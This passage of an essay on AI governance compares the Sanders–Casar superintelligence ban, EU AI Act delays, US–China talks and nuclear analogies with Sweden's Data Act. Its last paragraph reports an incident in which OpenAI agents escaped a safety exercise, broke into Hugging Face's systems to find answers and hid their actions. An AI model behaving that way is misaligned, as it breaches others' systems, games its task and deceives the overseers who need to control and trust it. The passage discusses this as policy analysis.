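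The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the paper doesn't derive them from past cases. But the record does support the general pattern that political obstacles are easier to undo than the spread of copies. DuPont, for example, soon dropped its opposition to cutting CFCs, but nobody has found a way to recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

A more serious problem is the paper's definition of "catastrophically dangerous", which includes any model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Some current models may already qualify. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to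 the use of AI in research and development. If that contribution is enough to meet the definition, part of the time available to act has already passed. Otherwise, governments need a clearer line, and Barnett accepts that nobody yet knows where to draw one.

The paper concludes that governments should act early because they may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. It recommends measures well short of a halt. Governments could find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities. These measures would be useful even to a government that never wanted a ban, but they would also give the state and a few cloud companies more power over who can use computers.

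### The American bill and the case against licensing

The most ambitious proposal for prior approval so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

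Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press, 2026). President Donald Trump opposes such controls and describes AI as a race that the United States must win. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then, but Casar wants the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on AI that designs better AI. Interest in oversight extends to the right, where the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025).

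Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems for what they might do. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy superintelligence or a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors had announced that today's models can automate. If they are right, the bill would outlaw products that leading companies already sell. The ban on possession might also criminalize people who have downloaded a capable open-weight model.

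Congress could fix much of this with better drafting, but Sweden's experience suggests that drafting alone would not be enough. The Data Act defined a personal register so broadly that the Board spent decades working out which registers mattered. AI regulators would have to define dangerous abilities while those abilities were still changing, and criminal penalties would depend on their definitions.

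The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against licensing in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider licences one of several policies meant to limit how many people and organisations have powerful AI. As AI becomes cheaper to build, they argue, enforcement must become more intrusive. Such policies also concentrate power, and if most of society depends on a few approved models, a single flaw can affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to misuse and accidents, whatever their source.

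Swedish history supports part of this argument. Public radio had the lawyers and patience to negotiate over its archive for eighteen months, which a small firm could hardly have done. Established AI companies would likewise find it easier than newcomers to get a licence, and they might welcome the reduced competition. The Swedish Board itself came to prefer general rules and inspections over permits.

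But inspections are enough only if society can recover from the harm done before an inspector finds the problem. A firm that recorded its employees' illnesses could delete the entries and pay compensation. If an AI model could help someone start a pandemic, an inspection after its release would be too late. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will produce catastrophes that good defences can't contain, while supporters of licensing think that a single bad release might cause one. The history of databases can't settle this disagreement, because no register could do comparable damage.

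Nicklas Lundblad, who has led public policy work at DeepMind, extends the case for general rules to data. Writing for CEPA, a think tank, he traces the principle that all data collection is suspect to Sweden's 1973 law and argues that it now prevents discoveries in health and other fields. He would regulate demonstrable harms instead. Most of the organisations that Sweden consulted in 1997 wanted much the same. But this approach would leave regulators little to do about a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

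Others accept licensing but not a ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency since 2023 and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The sponsors answer that their bill would also direct American diplomats to seek agreements with other countries. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set its own limits on risk.

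### Delay in Europe and talks with China

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly relies on supervision. Companies that make AI for sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, must generally check for themselves that their systems meet the Act's requirements. Developers of the most capable general models must notify the European Commission and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to train or release a model. This approach is closer to the notification system that Denmark chose for public registers in the 1970s than to Sweden's permits.

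Even so, the EU has postponed a large part of the act. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported that the political agreement did not delay the duties for general models or their enforcement.

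Legislators gave companies more time to prepare and added the ban on nudification apps in the same law. They evidently found it easier to forbid one hated application than to regulate many useful ones, which fits the earlier cases. The delay leaves the rules in place, but companies will keep building high-risk systems into their work in the meantime, so by 2028 the rules will apply to tools that many more people depend on.

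The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In September 2026 they set up a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one uses the ordinary term.

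After the two presidents met again in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). If the agreement holds, it will restrict one application without slowing the development of more powerful systems. The Montreal Protocol took effect only with measurable limits and trade penalties for countries outside it, and the talks have produced neither. The talks may still matter, since countries that can't discuss an accident are unlikely to agree on inspections.

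### Nuclear history and the limits of analogy

People interested in an AI treaty most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics usually say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are physical objects with one purpose, and states controlled them from the start, whereas AI is software with countless uses, and private companies develop it. People also disagree about AI's dangers far more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

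Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without providing a policy to copy. Nuclear history offers both concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about what fails. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. An AI treaty that froze development while one country was ahead might fail for the same reason. The episode also shows that a crisis can make radical ideas acceptable, at least for a few years.

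The nuclear analogy also helps with verification. Some of the works compare AI chips to uranium, since both are essential inputs that inspectors could count even when they can't see how they are used. But chips are easier to hide because they give off no radiation. More importantly, a country that acquires a bomb design still has to make the nuclear material, whereas someone who steals a trained model can run it straight away, and controls on chips would not undo the theft.

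Hatz makes a good case that researchers find the comparison with nuclear history fruitful. It is harder to tell whether the comparison leads to better policy, because the review included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. Writers who thought the comparison was useless were unlikely to produce such works. Hatz also notes that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can know which of its outcomes were luck.

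Critics of historical analogy have at least three good reasons to expect AI to be different, including how fast it changes. Sweden took eight years to relieve its Board of routine permits, and the Data Act survived the delay. At even the slowest estimated rate of progress in training methods, the computing power needed to train a given AI model would fall more than 6,000-fold in that time. An AI law corrected only once a decade, as was safe in the age of mainframes, might be obsolete before its first review.

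The stakes may also be higher with AI, so success may require stricter compliance. The Montreal Protocol worked despite some illegal production of CFCs, because the damage depended on total emissions. Suppose the world had ten million AI chips and inspectors tracked 95 per cent of them. The missing 500,000 could still train five models on 100,000 chips each. If one such model could cause a catastrophe, a rate of compliance that saved the ozone layer would not be good enough. Fear of a catastrophe could also make governments try harder than they did with databases, but they would have to agree about the danger first.

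The third difference is that regulators can use AI to regulate AI. An authority with good AI could read far more applications than the Swedish Board's staff could, compare them with companies' records and search satellite pictures for undeclared data centres. This weakens one of the main lessons of the Data Act, that a fixed staff falls behind. Applicants would have the same tools, though, and could use them to produce more applications or more convincing excuses.

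AI systems might also evade controls without anyone telling them to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. Owners of banned products have often lied to inspectors, but the products themselves played no part in the deception. Regulators would therefore be wise to rely on evidence that software can't easily falsify, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity that reaches it.
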